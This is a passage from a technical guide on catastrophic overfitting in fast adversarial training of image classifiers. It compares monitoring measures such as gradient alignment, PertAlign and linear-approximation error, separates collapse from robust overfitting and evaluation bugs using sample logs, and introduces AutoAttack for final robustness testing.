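| 24 | 51.2% | 39.4% | 45.1% | 5.7 | 11.8 | – |
| 25 | 58.3% | 34.6% | 45.1% | 10.5 | 23.7 | Collapse |
| 26 | 85.0% | 1.2% | 45.1% | 43.9 | 83.8 | Collapse |

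In epoch 22, the gap reaches 14.4 points, but accuracy recovers in the next epoch. An alarm threshold of 10 points would have produced a false alarm. In epoch 24, the gap is 5.7 points, within the range of Pan's healthy runs.

The collapse has begun by the end of epoch 25. PGD-10 accuracy is only 4.8 points lower than in epoch 24, so an alarm that compared consecutive readings with a ten-point threshold would not trigger. However, accuracy is 10.5 points below the best reading, and the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy has reached 23.7 points. A threshold of 12 points below the best reading would have delayed the alarm until epoch 26, when almost no robustness was left.

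The minibatch check would probably also have detected the collapse an epoch late. With 128 new images, a true accuracy of 34.6% can easily produce a reading from 26% to 43%, and even 26% is less than 25 points below the best reading in the table. In epoch 26, any set of 128 images would show the collapse.

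## Measuring gradient direction and local curvature

A PGD check shows that a network has lost its robustness but reveals little about how the loss around each image has changed. Researchers have used at least nine other measures to study that change. All of them test the assumption behind FGSM that the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget. Most take less computation than PGD-10, and the values of three have changed before accuracy did.

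### Angles between gradients

If the loss is linear around an image, its gradient points the same way everywhere within the budget. The cosine measures how far two directions a and b agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, and a value of 0.05 still means almost no agreement.

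**Gradient alignment** compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η away, anywhere within the budget:

average over images and η of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

In a CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a gradient alignment of 0.85 at the start of training and 0.95 just before the collapse. It then fell to 0.05 within an epoch. The high starting value helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

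Measuring gradient alignment takes two gradient computations per image. Using it as a training penalty makes a run about three times as slow, because the weight update then has to differentiate through the gradient itself. Monitoring alignment without penalizing it doesn't require this extra differentiation.

A sudden drop in gradient alignment is the warning sign of catastrophic overfitting, but a slow decline is normal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a slow decline in PGD training on CIFAR-10, and in FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, where no collapse followed.

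**The FGSM–PGD cosine** is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that the two attacks produce for the same image. If both attacks changed every pixel by the full budget, the cosine would equal the share of pixels they change in the same direction minus the share they change in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.8 would then mean agreement on 90% of pixels, and a cosine of 0 would mean agreement on half, as expected by chance. These figures are approximate because PGD changes some pixels by less than the full budget.

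In a plain FGSM run, Pan measured a cosine of 0.82 at the last checkpoint before collapse and 0.00 at the next, 100 batches later. For the running average of the weights, the cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. The cosine also identified the collapsed checkpoint whose PGD-10 accuracy on validation images had looked normal, with a value of only 0.055.

With PGD-10, calculating the cosine takes eleven gradient computations per image. A monitor that already runs FGSM and PGD-10 on the same images only has to save both perturbations and compare them.

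**PertAlign**, short for perturbation alignment, compares the gradient where the training attack starts with the gradient where it ends. Teymourian and colleagues define it as

cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η + δ, y) )

where η is the random start and δ the attack step. Training computes the first gradient to build the attack. The second becomes available if the backward pass that updates the weights continues one layer further, to the image. PertAlign therefore costs almost nothing.

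For a short step of size α in direction v, Teymourian and colleagues derive

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α² / 2) × ‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g. PertAlign therefore falls when the curvature of the loss changes the gradient's direction. The approximation may not hold for a full FGSM step, so it is more useful for understanding what PertAlign responds to than for predicting its value.

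PertAlign is often lower than gradient alignment in a healthy network because the loss has higher curvature in the attack direction than in a random one. During catastrophic overfitting, both fall sharply and the difference between them disappears.

### Points along the step

Kim and colleagues measured boundary distortion as a ratio of two counts:

d = (images correct at both ends of the step but wrong somewhere between) / (images correct at both ends)

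Here are five invented images, with the network's answer at five points along the step:

| Image | No change | ¼ step | ½ step | ¾ step | Full step | Correct at both ends? | Distorted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right | yes | no |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | yes | yes |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | no | – |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | no | – |
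| E | right | right | wrong | right | right | yes | yes |

The network classifies images A, B and E correctly at both ends but misclassifies B and E in between, so the distortion ratio is 2/3, or 67%. FGSM accuracy is 80% because the network classifies every image except C correctly after the full step. It classifies only image A correctly at all five points.

The result depends on which points are tested. Testing only at ¼ and ¾ would miss the dip in image E and give a ratio of 1/3. Kim and colleagues used 100 points per image, which takes one gradient computation and 100 forward passes. If a forward pass takes half as much compute as a forward-backward pass, as they assume, this is about five times the compute of PGD-10. Four points would take less than a third as much compute as PGD-10, but they could miss narrow dips.

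In Kim and colleagues' run, the ratio detected both collapses but predicted neither.

Testing a finished network with FGSM steps of several lengths shows the same distortion. Teymourian and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255:

| FGSM step in the test | Accuracy after FGSM training (collapsed) | Accuracy after PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 70.9% |
| 5/255 | 91.3% | 64.1% |
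| 9/255 | 58.1% | 50.9% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 40.7% |
| 17/255 | 41.2% | 31.5% |

Accuracy should fall as the step grows, as it does for the PGD-trained network, but the collapsed network was less accurate at 3/255 than at 17/255. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was below 0.2% at all five budgets.

FGSM accuracy peaked at longer steps in networks that collapsed at larger training budgets. The peak was sharper in networks that collapsed at smaller budgets, so testing only two or three step lengths could miss it.

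### The loss against a linear forecast

Another way to detect curvature is to predict the loss at a new point and compare the prediction with the actual loss.

**The non-linearity measure** of Kim and colleagues does this for the full FGSM step:

γ = [ L(x + δ) − L(x) ] − ε × ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

The last term is the sum of the absolute gradient values of all pixels, multiplied by the budget. It equals how much the loss would rise if the gradient stayed constant. If the predicted rise is 2.0 but the loss only goes from 0.5 to 0.6, γ is 0.1 − 2.0 = −1.9.

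Kim and colleagues averaged γ over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the average became negative when the random-start FGSM run collapsed. At the end of training, that network had many images with a clearly negative γ, while a network trained with two-step PGD had few. Plain FGSM training already computes every term in γ, so measuring it takes no extra computation. However, the scale of γ depends on the loss, and γ can also be small when the network classifies an image so confidently that the loss and gradient are close to zero.

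**Abnormal adversarial examples** are training images whose loss falls when the attack is supposed to raise it. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, count an image as abnormal if

L(x + η + δ) < L(x + η)

In training with random-start FGSM at a budget of 16/255, there were a few abnormal examples before the network collapsed in epoch 9. Their number grew 19-fold in that epoch and was about 66 times its earlier level in epoch 10. Over 18 batches within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

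Lin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which training on abnormal examples distorts the loss further, which produces more of these examples. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so they seem to speed up the collapse without being its only cause.

The count requires almost no extra computation because training already computes both losses. The trainer only has to keep the losses for each image instead of averaging them over the batch.

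**The linear-approximation error** needs no attack. ELLE, the single-step method of Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, draws two random points u and w within the budget and a random fraction a between 0 and 1. It then computes

error = [ L((1 − a)u + aw) − (1 − a)L(u) − aL(w) ]²

If the loss is 0.8 at u and 1.2 at w, a linear loss would be 1.0 halfway between them. An actual loss of 1.3 there gives a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. The calculation takes three forward passes and no gradients. For a smooth loss, the difference before squaring depends mainly on the second derivative along the line from u to w, which is zero if the loss is linear.

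In a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error jumped when gradient alignment and accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell. Its level before this collapse is harder to interpret, because during the first 15 epochs it was already about ten times as high as in a run that penalised it.

A variant called ELLE-A switches its penalty to full strength whenever the error on a batch exceeds the mean of all earlier values by more than two standard deviations. If the values followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of batches would exceed this limit by chance, or roughly nine per epoch. That rate is acceptable for an automatic response that fades over the following batches, but far too high if a person has to inspect each alarm.

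With the ELLE penalty, a 30-epoch run took Abad Rocamora and colleagues 6.3 minutes, compared with 5.1 for plain FGSM and 15.9 for the gradient alignment penalty. But a trainer who penalises a measure should not also rely on it as a check. ELLE trains networks to keep their linear approximation error low, yet at least one ELLE-trained network in Pan and Yao's benchmark still did badly under AutoAttack.

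### The size of gradients and perturbations

Kim and colleagues also recorded the length of the loss gradient at each image. In the epoch when their run finally collapsed, the average squared length peaked at about 35 times its earlier value, which corresponds to a roughly sixfold increase in length. Anyone logging gradient norms should note whether they are squared, because an alarm threshold set for one measure will not work for the other.

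FGSM computes this gradient at every step, so measuring its norm requires no extra backward pass. But the norm is hard to interpret, because the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct label and grows when the network is confidently wrong. Cosines avoid this problem because they don't depend on the gradient's length.

The average absolute change per pixel under seven-step PGD fell as the network collapsed. Each step moves a pixel by 2/255, so a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of an 8/255 budget after four steps. If the sign changes at every step, the pixel moves back and forth and ends near where it began. The smaller perturbations therefore suggest that the gradient keeps changing direction inside the budget, and show that PGD no longer needs the whole budget to fool the network.

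This measure requires no extra computation if the monitor already runs PGD. Its value depends on the number and size of the PGD steps, so readings are comparable only when both are the same.

### Do any of them give a warning?

Measurements taken once per epoch have given little warning of catastrophic overfitting. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, gradient alignment and the FGSM–PGD cosine fell in the same epoch as PGD accuracy.

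More frequent measurements did show a change before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. Pan measured the FGSM–PGD cosine every 50 batches in plain FGSM runs with three seeds, and it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop. By the rough conversion above, the share of pixels on which the two attacks matched fell from 90% to 66%.

The cosine's variance also rose 150- to 280-fold in two of the seeds over the last 3,000 batches (about eight epochs) before the drop. The correlation between consecutive readings rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Pan links this to critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches an abrupt change.

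The fall in the cosine could itself account for much of this. A steady fall from 0.79 to 0.32 has a variance of about 0.018. If the cosine normally varied with a standard deviation of 0.01, that would be about 180 times its normal variance. The fall would also raise the correlation between consecutive readings. The variance may therefore add little to what a plot of the cosine already shows.

Teymourian and colleagues found a shorter warning time of about 50 batches. In the plain FGSM run they plot, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to drop at batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples and the linear-approximation error changed later than these two cosine measures. Their warning time may be shorter than the 200 to 300 batches found in the other work because of differences in the measures, the training schedules or how each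 group judged where the fall began.

A warning this short is easy to miss with one reading per epoch. Pan's set-up has 383 batches per epoch, so an end-of-epoch reading would fall within a window of 200 to 300 batches in 52–78% of collapses, and within a 50-batch window in about 13%. Some of those readings would look normal because they would come too early in the decline.

The epoch-level statistics that flagged only 3 of 11 collapsed benchmark runs came from ordinary logs, so their result doesn't show how well a cosine measured once per epoch would detect collapse.

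Such a warning also leaves very little time to react. At Wong and colleagues' speed of 25 seconds per epoch, 300 batches take about 19 seconds and 50 batches about three, so only an automatic response could use it. Teymourian and colleagues' training method responds automatically by shortening the attack step when a quantity closely related to PertAlign falls.

The evidence for an early warning comes from a handful of plain FGSM runs on CIFAR-10, all of which collapsed. Estimating how often a falling cosine is a false alarm would require applying a fixed threshold to many healthy runs as well. It is also unclear whether the warning occurs with a random start. Lin and colleagues used a random start, and in their run the number of abnormal examples rose as robust accuracy fell, not clearly before.

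A network can have low local linearity without collapsing. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports experiments with a simple network in which high local linearity might have been enough to prevent a collapse but was not necessary. One of Pan's networks collapsed even though its cosine stayed high to the end of training, so a high cosine does not guarantee robustness.

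### Measuring between epochs

Suppose a probe needs c forward-backward passes per image and runs on one training-sized batch every m batches. FGSM training uses two passes per image, so the probe adds a share of

c / (2 × m)

to the computation. Every 50 batches, the FGSM–PGD cosine with PGD-10 adds 11% and gradient alignment 2%. Every ten batches, they add 55% and 10%. Frequent PGD probes would therefore use up much of the saving that makes single-step training attractive.

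Probes that draw random numbers can also change which seeds collapse, as they did in Pan's experiments. A researcher who reruns a collapsed seed with probes may see no collapse. Comparing collapse rates with and without probes requires many seeds.

PertAlign, the abnormal count and the gradient norm reuse quantities from training and draw no random numbers of their own, so they avoid this problem. Other probes need a separate random number generator.

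It makes sense to log PertAlign and the abnormal count at every batch, and to run the PGD-10 check early if PertAlign suddenly drops. PertAlign's normal level differs between datasets. Teymourian and colleagues found it lower on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, than on CIFAR-10, even with a method that prevented collapse on both. The trainer should therefore compare each reading with recent values from the same run and use PGD accuracy to decide whether the network has collapsed.

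The costs in the table are for one batch every 50 batches, as a share of FGSM training.

| Measure | Added cost | Timing | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 2% | About 50 batches early in one run; same epoch in another | Also declines slowly in healthy runs |
| FGSM–PGD cosine | 11%; almost none if the monitor runs both attacks | 200–300 batches early in three runs | Stayed healthy in one collapsed run |
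| PertAlign | Almost none | About 50 batches early in one run | Normal level varies between datasets |
| Distortion ratio | 51% with 100 points; 3% with four | Same epoch as the collapse | Too few points miss narrow dips; unsuited to DeepFool training |
| Non-linearity measure γ | 1.5%; almost none in plain FGSM training | With the collapse | Scale depends on the loss and on confidence |
| Abnormal adversarial examples | Almost none | With the collapse; later than the cosines in one run | A few occur in healthy networks |
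| Linear-approximation error | 1.5% | With the collapse; later than the cosines in one run | Level differs tenfold between healthy runs; frequent false alarms at two standard deviations |
| Input-gradient norm | Almost none | With the collapse | Also changes with the network's confidence |
| Size of PGD perturbations | 7% with seven steps; almost none if the monitor runs PGD | With the collapse | Depends on the number and size of steps |

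## Telling the collapse from gradual overfitting and other faults

A fall in PGD accuracy does not always mean catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting also lowers it, and a run that never learned or a mistake in the evaluation code can produce a similar log. Each fault needs a different response, so the trainer should identify the fault before changing anything.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. Clean test accuracy hardly changed, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

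The decline averages less than 0.1 points per epoch, so it shows up only in a comparison with the best epoch so far.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets. The table gives accuracy under PGD on test images:

| Dataset and budget | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
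| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The size of the ImageNet drop is uncertain because accuracy there still had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs.

The decline often follows a cut in the learning rate, but it can begin without one. On SVHN it began before the first cut, probably because that run started at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 value. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves with the same decline and a lower peak. Wider networks were more robust overall but still lost accuracy after their best epoch.

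Keeping an earlier checkpoint recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. An 18-layer network scored 53.1% on the test set when 1,000 held-out images were used to choose the checkpoint, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping clearly beat early stopping alone.

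Averaging the weights also helps PGD training. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.0% to 19.8% on Tiny ImageNet. The results with and without averaging both use the best checkpoint, so the gain can't come only from avoiding the decline late in training.

### Five differences

| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
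|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually most of the robust accuracy within an epoch | Several points over tens of epochs |
| Training and test images | Robustness to PGD disappears on both | It falls on test images and keeps rising on training images |
| Weak and strong attacks | Accuracy rises under the training attack and falls to near zero under PGD | Test accuracy falls even under the training attack |
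| Gradient alignment | Drops from about 0.95 to 0.05 | No sudden drop known |
| Multi-step training | Usually prevents it if the steps are short | Does not prevent it |

Comparing PGD results on training and test images is the most useful of these checks for a trainer who already has a PGD monitor. It only requires running the same attack on a fixed set of training images.

Speed is a less reliable sign, because the DeepFool collapse described earlier took about 30 epochs. The evidence on gradient alignment is also thin. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment decline slowly under PGD training, but that run lasted 30 epochs, probably too short to show much robust overfitting.

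Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on gradual and catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*. Between the best and the last checkpoint of PGD-10 training, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 45.2% under PGD-20 and from 48.0% to 42.7% under AutoAttack. The network trained with random-start FGSM ended at 0.00% under both attacks. Clean accuracy was 83.6% for the PGD-trained network and 87.8% for the collapsed one, so anyone choosing by clean accuracy alone would have picked the collapsed network.

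Catastrophic overfitting becomes more likely as the perturbation budget grows, whereas robust overfitting seems to be worst at medium budgets. For PGD training, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that the drop from best to last checkpoint was 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. The drop was also mild at 2/255.

### Each failure without the other

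Robust overfitting can occur without a collapse, as it does in PGD training. Two experiments are evidence that the collapse in single-step training is a separate kind of overfitting rather than an extreme form of the same one.

Rice and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM on a long schedule. With the usual step size of 10/255, training eventually collapsed. A step size of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy on test images still fell from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2% by the end. A shorter, 50-epoch run with a cyclic learning rate avoided this decline and finished at 46.8%.

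Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached the same conclusion with GradAlign, their penalty on low gradient alignment. They trained separate CIFAR-10 models for different numbers of epochs, up to 200, with three seeds for each length. None collapsed, but the longer runs ended with slightly lower robust and higher clean accuracy. Keeping the loss nearly linear therefore prevented the collapse but not the gradual decline in robust accuracy.

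The evidence on the size of that decline is weaker. Xie and colleagues' GradAlign models finished with scores far below those of PGD-trained models, but final scores can't show whether the drop was gradual or sudden.

Remedies for gradual overfitting don't work well against the collapse either. Lin and colleagues tried AugMix and RandAugment, two standard ways of varying the training images. Each raised the final PGD-20 accuracy of PGD training by about 2.6 points but left that of random-start FGSM training at 0.00%. Zhao and colleagues found that an ℓ2 penalty, a common remedy for ordinary overfitting, did not stop models from losing robustness late in fast training.

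### A proposed common mechanism

Catastrophic and gradual overfitting can occur separately, but they may have the same cause. The 2025 cross-class features study proposes that in both cases the network forgets features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

Its argument starts with the training labels, which give all the probability to one class. Wheels raise the score for "truck" even when the image shows a car. Once the loss is low, the network can lower it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. But wheels also help the network tell a car from a frog, so relying on them less makes test images easier to attack.

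To measure this, the study looks at the network's last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the products. The products for class i form its attribution vector Aᵢ, which the study averages over attacked test images of that class. The similarity of two classes is the cosine between their vectors, and the overall measure, called class attribution similarity or CAS, adds up the positive values:

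CAS = sum over all pairs i ≠ j of max( cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), 0 )

Suppose the three features are a car's roof, a truck's cargo box and wheels. If cars have the vector (3, 0, 4) and trucks have (0, 3, 4), the cosine between them is 16/25 = 0.64. If the contribution of wheels falls from 4 to 1 in both vectors, the cosine falls to 0.1. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so CAS can't exceed 90.

The study's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were:

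| Checkpoint | CAS | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| PGD training, best | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| PGD training, last | 9.0 | 42.5% |
| Single-step training, after the collapse | 2.1 | Near 0% |

CAS falls in both gradual and catastrophic overfitting, but much further in catastrophic overfitting. The study also found the drop from best to last checkpoint on CIFAR-100, on Tiny ImageNet and in a small vision transformer, all with multi-step training. It reports only one experiment on catastrophic overfitting.

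That is evidence of only a loose association. The last PGD checkpoint had a much lower CAS than the one from epoch 10 but was 5.6 points more robust, so CAS does not track robustness over a whole run. It is also unclear whether a low CAS causes the loss of robustness or results from it. The study computes CAS from attacked images, and a successful attack changes the features in those images, so a network that had lost its robustness for some other reason might also have a low CAS.

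The study proves that, for a linear classifier with three classes, training against the worst allowed change drops shared features once the budget is large enough. The proof doesn't cover catastrophic overfitting, which begins when a single step no longer finds the worst change, so it doesn't settle this question.

The forgetting explanation also predicts that softer labels help the network keep shared features. Pan's plain FGSM runs used heavy label smoothing, and all three collapsed by epoch 21. This is some evidence against forgetting as the main cause, though nobody measured CAS in those runs. A better test would force a network to keep its shared features during FGSM training and check whether it still collapsed.

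Lin and colleagues had proposed a different link between catastrophic and robust overfitting in 2023. When either began, their networks suddenly became very confident about some training images, which they called over-memorization. To test whether this caused the failures, they stopped training on images whose clean loss was low. With this change, random-start FGSM training ended with 47.1% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 17.1% under AutoAttack. In PGD training, the same change raised final PGD-20 accuracy from 45.2% to 52.5% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 42.7% to 32.9%, so judged by AutoAttack, it made robust overfitting worse.

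Altering those images worked better than removing them. With RandAugment, random-start FGSM training ended at 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and PGD training at 46.6%. But with AugMix on CIFAR-100, the single-step run still collapsed to 0.00%. Lin and colleagues do not give a theoretical explanation for the link.

### Faults that resemble a collapse

Some networks never learn and end up predicting the same class for every input. On CIFAR-10, such a network has about 10% accuracy with or without an attack, and its training loss stays near ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the loss of a network that gives every class equal probability.

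Training can collapse to a constant classifier on one seed and not on others. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's five runs of free training on SVHN at 8/255, clean accuracy averaged 75.3% with a standard deviation of 28.4 points, and robust accuracy averaged 43.2% with a standard deviation of 12.3. Four normal runs at about 90% and 49%, plus one constant classifier at 18.5%, would give these figures. To avoid such failures, they raised the perturbation budget gradually from zero over the first five epochs on SVHN, but all five free-training runs at 12/255 still became constant classifiers.

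A network can also learn a little and then stall. CIFAR-10 models trained with GradAlign at a budget of 32/255 reached only 23.1% clean and 12.9% robust accuracy, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no sign of a collapse.

Low clean accuracy alone does not show whether a model has collapsed. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, NuAT scored 26.6% on clean Tiny ImageNet images and 15.1% under PGD-50, so it kept more than half of its accuracy under attack. Kim and colleagues' collapsed Tiny ImageNet model had almost the same clean accuracy, 26.2%, but scored 0.0% under PGD.

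Unusually high clean accuracy can be a warning. Two of Pan's unguarded CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended with clean accuracy above 92%, while the two that did not collapse had 79–80%. In one of the collapsed runs, validation PGD-10 accuracy stayed high to the end, so monitoring it missed the collapse, but comparing the run's clean accuracy with that of the other runs would have raised suspicion.

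Divergence is easier to recognise. The weight updates grow until the loss becomes huge or NaN, and clean accuracy drops to chance along with robust accuracy. Training in 16-bit precision adds to the risk because that format can't hold values above 65,504. In a collapse, the training loss stays low and the network still classifies clean images far better than chance.

Mistakes in the attack code can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low. If the code steps down the loss gradient instead of up, PGD accuracy rises above clean accuracy. Wrong units are harder to spot. Many training scripts divide pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. An attack that applies 8/255 to these rescaled values changes the real pixels by only about 2/255, so the model looks far more robust than it is.

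Small differences between correct implementations are normal, but a difference of twenty points needs another explanation. On two existing models, Rice and colleagues' version of PGD gave robust accuracies 0.9 points lower than the version they had used first.

Averaged weights can appear to have collapsed when the fault is in their batch normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network with a mean and variance collected during training. The averaged weights produce values with a different mean and variance, so the old statistics can ruin their predictions. Pan found that averaged weights scored at chance until he recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images, which takes only forward passes. Without this step, a trainer could wrongly conclude that the average had failed along with the current weights. Clean accuracy helps identify this fault, because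 it falls to chance too.

Random variation between epochs can look like robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues added unlabelled images to the training data, robust accuracy was 6.9 points higher at the best epoch than on average over the last five. They attribute most of this gap to large swings between epochs, since the curve showed no severe decline. Looking at the whole curve therefore helps show whether a gap between the best and last readings comes from overfitting.

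### Four logs

These invented CIFAR-10 runs all use a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column comes from a fixed set of training images and the others from held-out images.

| Run | Epoch | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-10, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 76% | 51% | 45% | 47% |
| A | 102 | 82% | 58% | 51% | 56% |
| A | 140 | 83% | 55% | 46% | 70% |
| A | 199 | 84% | 52% | 42% | 81% |
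| B | 1 | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| B | 5 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| B | 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| C | 40 | 79% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| C | 41 | 84% | 79% | 6% | 7% |
| C | 42 | 86% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 60 | 80% | 54% | 46% | 49% |
| D | 61 | 80% | 54% | 10% | 11% |
| D | 62 | 80% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

Run A has robust overfitting. The learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and held-out PGD accuracy peaked at 51% soon after. By epoch 199 it had fallen nine points, enough to trigger an alarm set at eight points. But PGD accuracy on training images had risen to 81%, and held-out FGSM and PGD accuracy had fallen together. The checkpoint from epoch 102 is the one to keep.

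Run B never learned. Its clean, FGSM and PGD accuracy are identical in every epoch, which means the network predicts the same class for every input. The accuracy changes slightly between epochs 1 and 5 only because the network switched to another class. A monitor that looks for a drop from the best reading would not flag this run, because the network never had any robustness to lose.

Run C shows catastrophic overfitting. In one epoch, PGD accuracy falls by about 40 points on both training and held-out images, while FGSM accuracy rises by 26 points. Robust overfitting could not cause the drop on training images, and divergence would have lowered clean accuracy.

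The apparent collapse in run D comes from a faulty evaluation script. PGD accuracy has fallen by 36 points on held-out images and 38 points on training images, and the gap between FGSM and PGD is 44 points, so the monitor from the earlier section would report a collapse. But clean and FGSM accuracy have not moved, which would be odd after such a large change in the network. The trainer had restarted the run after epoch 60 with a new evaluation script. On the saved weights from epoch 60, the new script gives a held-out PGD accuracy of 10%, while the old one gave 46%. Since the weights are the same, the difference comes from the script. The new version never clips the perturbation, so ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel 20/255 from its starting point, two and a half times the budget.

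## Confirming a finished model with several attacks

A run can finish with a normal log and still produce a model that has no robustness. The monitor uses an attack that takes little compute on a small set of images, so the trainer also needs a stronger test of the exact weights they intend to keep. This test should use images that influenced neither training nor the choice of checkpoint.

An attack can prove that an image is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because a better attack might find a perturbation it missed. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true value. A good final test combines attacks that work in different ways, so that a flaw in one is unlikely to affect them all.

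### The order of the tests

The quick tests should come first, since a collapsed model often fails one of them within minutes. The table gives compute in forward-backward passes per image, counting a forward pass alone as half.

| Test | Maximum cost per image | Usual result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.5 | 69–85% |
| FGSM | 1.5 | Well below clean accuracy |
| PGD-10, PGD-20 and PGD-50 | 80 in total | At most 2 points lower with 50 steps than with 10 |
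| PGD-50-10 | 500 | Slightly below PGD-50 |
| AutoAttack | About 4,400 | 2–6 points below PGD-50 |
| Longer gradient-free attack | 5,000 per restart, with 10,000 queries | Several points above AutoAttack |
| Transfer attack | 0.5, plus the attack on the source model | Close to clean accuracy if the source model is not robust |

The figures for clean images, PGD steps and AutoAttack come from Pan and Yao's benchmark. For 19 of its 21 methods, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.0 to 6.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. On Tiny ImageNet, the difference was 5 to 8 points.

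The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 are SSAT and ELLE. SSAT, the single-step method of Kim and colleagues that checks several points along the attack step, scored 51.5% under PGD-50 and 38.3% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across seeds. PGD-50 clearly overstates the robustness of the SSAT models, but none of them has collapsed. For ELLE, the gap between the two scores does come from a collapse.

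AutoAttack can take more computation than training the model did. For a model with 80% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, a full test on 10,000 images takes roughly 23 million passes, even if the tester skips images on which an earlier attack has already succeeded. A 100-epoch FGSM training run takes about 10 million. Testing a collapsed model takes far less, because the early attacks succeed on nearly every image. Someone who only wants to rule out a collapse can run AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

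### AutoAttack's four parts

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which was designed to remove choices that testers often get wrong, such as PGD's step size. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

**APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size over 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. The step size starts at twice the budget so that the attack searches widely at first. At set points, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. This corrects for a badly chosen step size, but the attack still depends on the gradient of the cross-entropy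 loss.

The gradient an attack follows can vanish when the model is very confident. Suppose the correct class has a score of 200 and every other class scores 50 or less. The other classes then have probabilities of about 10⁻⁶⁵ or lower, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes exactly zero, so the attack can't move. Dividing all the scores by 100 restores a usable gradient without changing the model's answers. Croce and Hein rescaled the scores this way in Atzmon and colleagues' model, whose gradients were almost entirely zero, and PGD became much more effective.

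**APGD-T** avoids this problem with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It uses the same adaptive steps but tries to make the model choose a particular wrong class t:

loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

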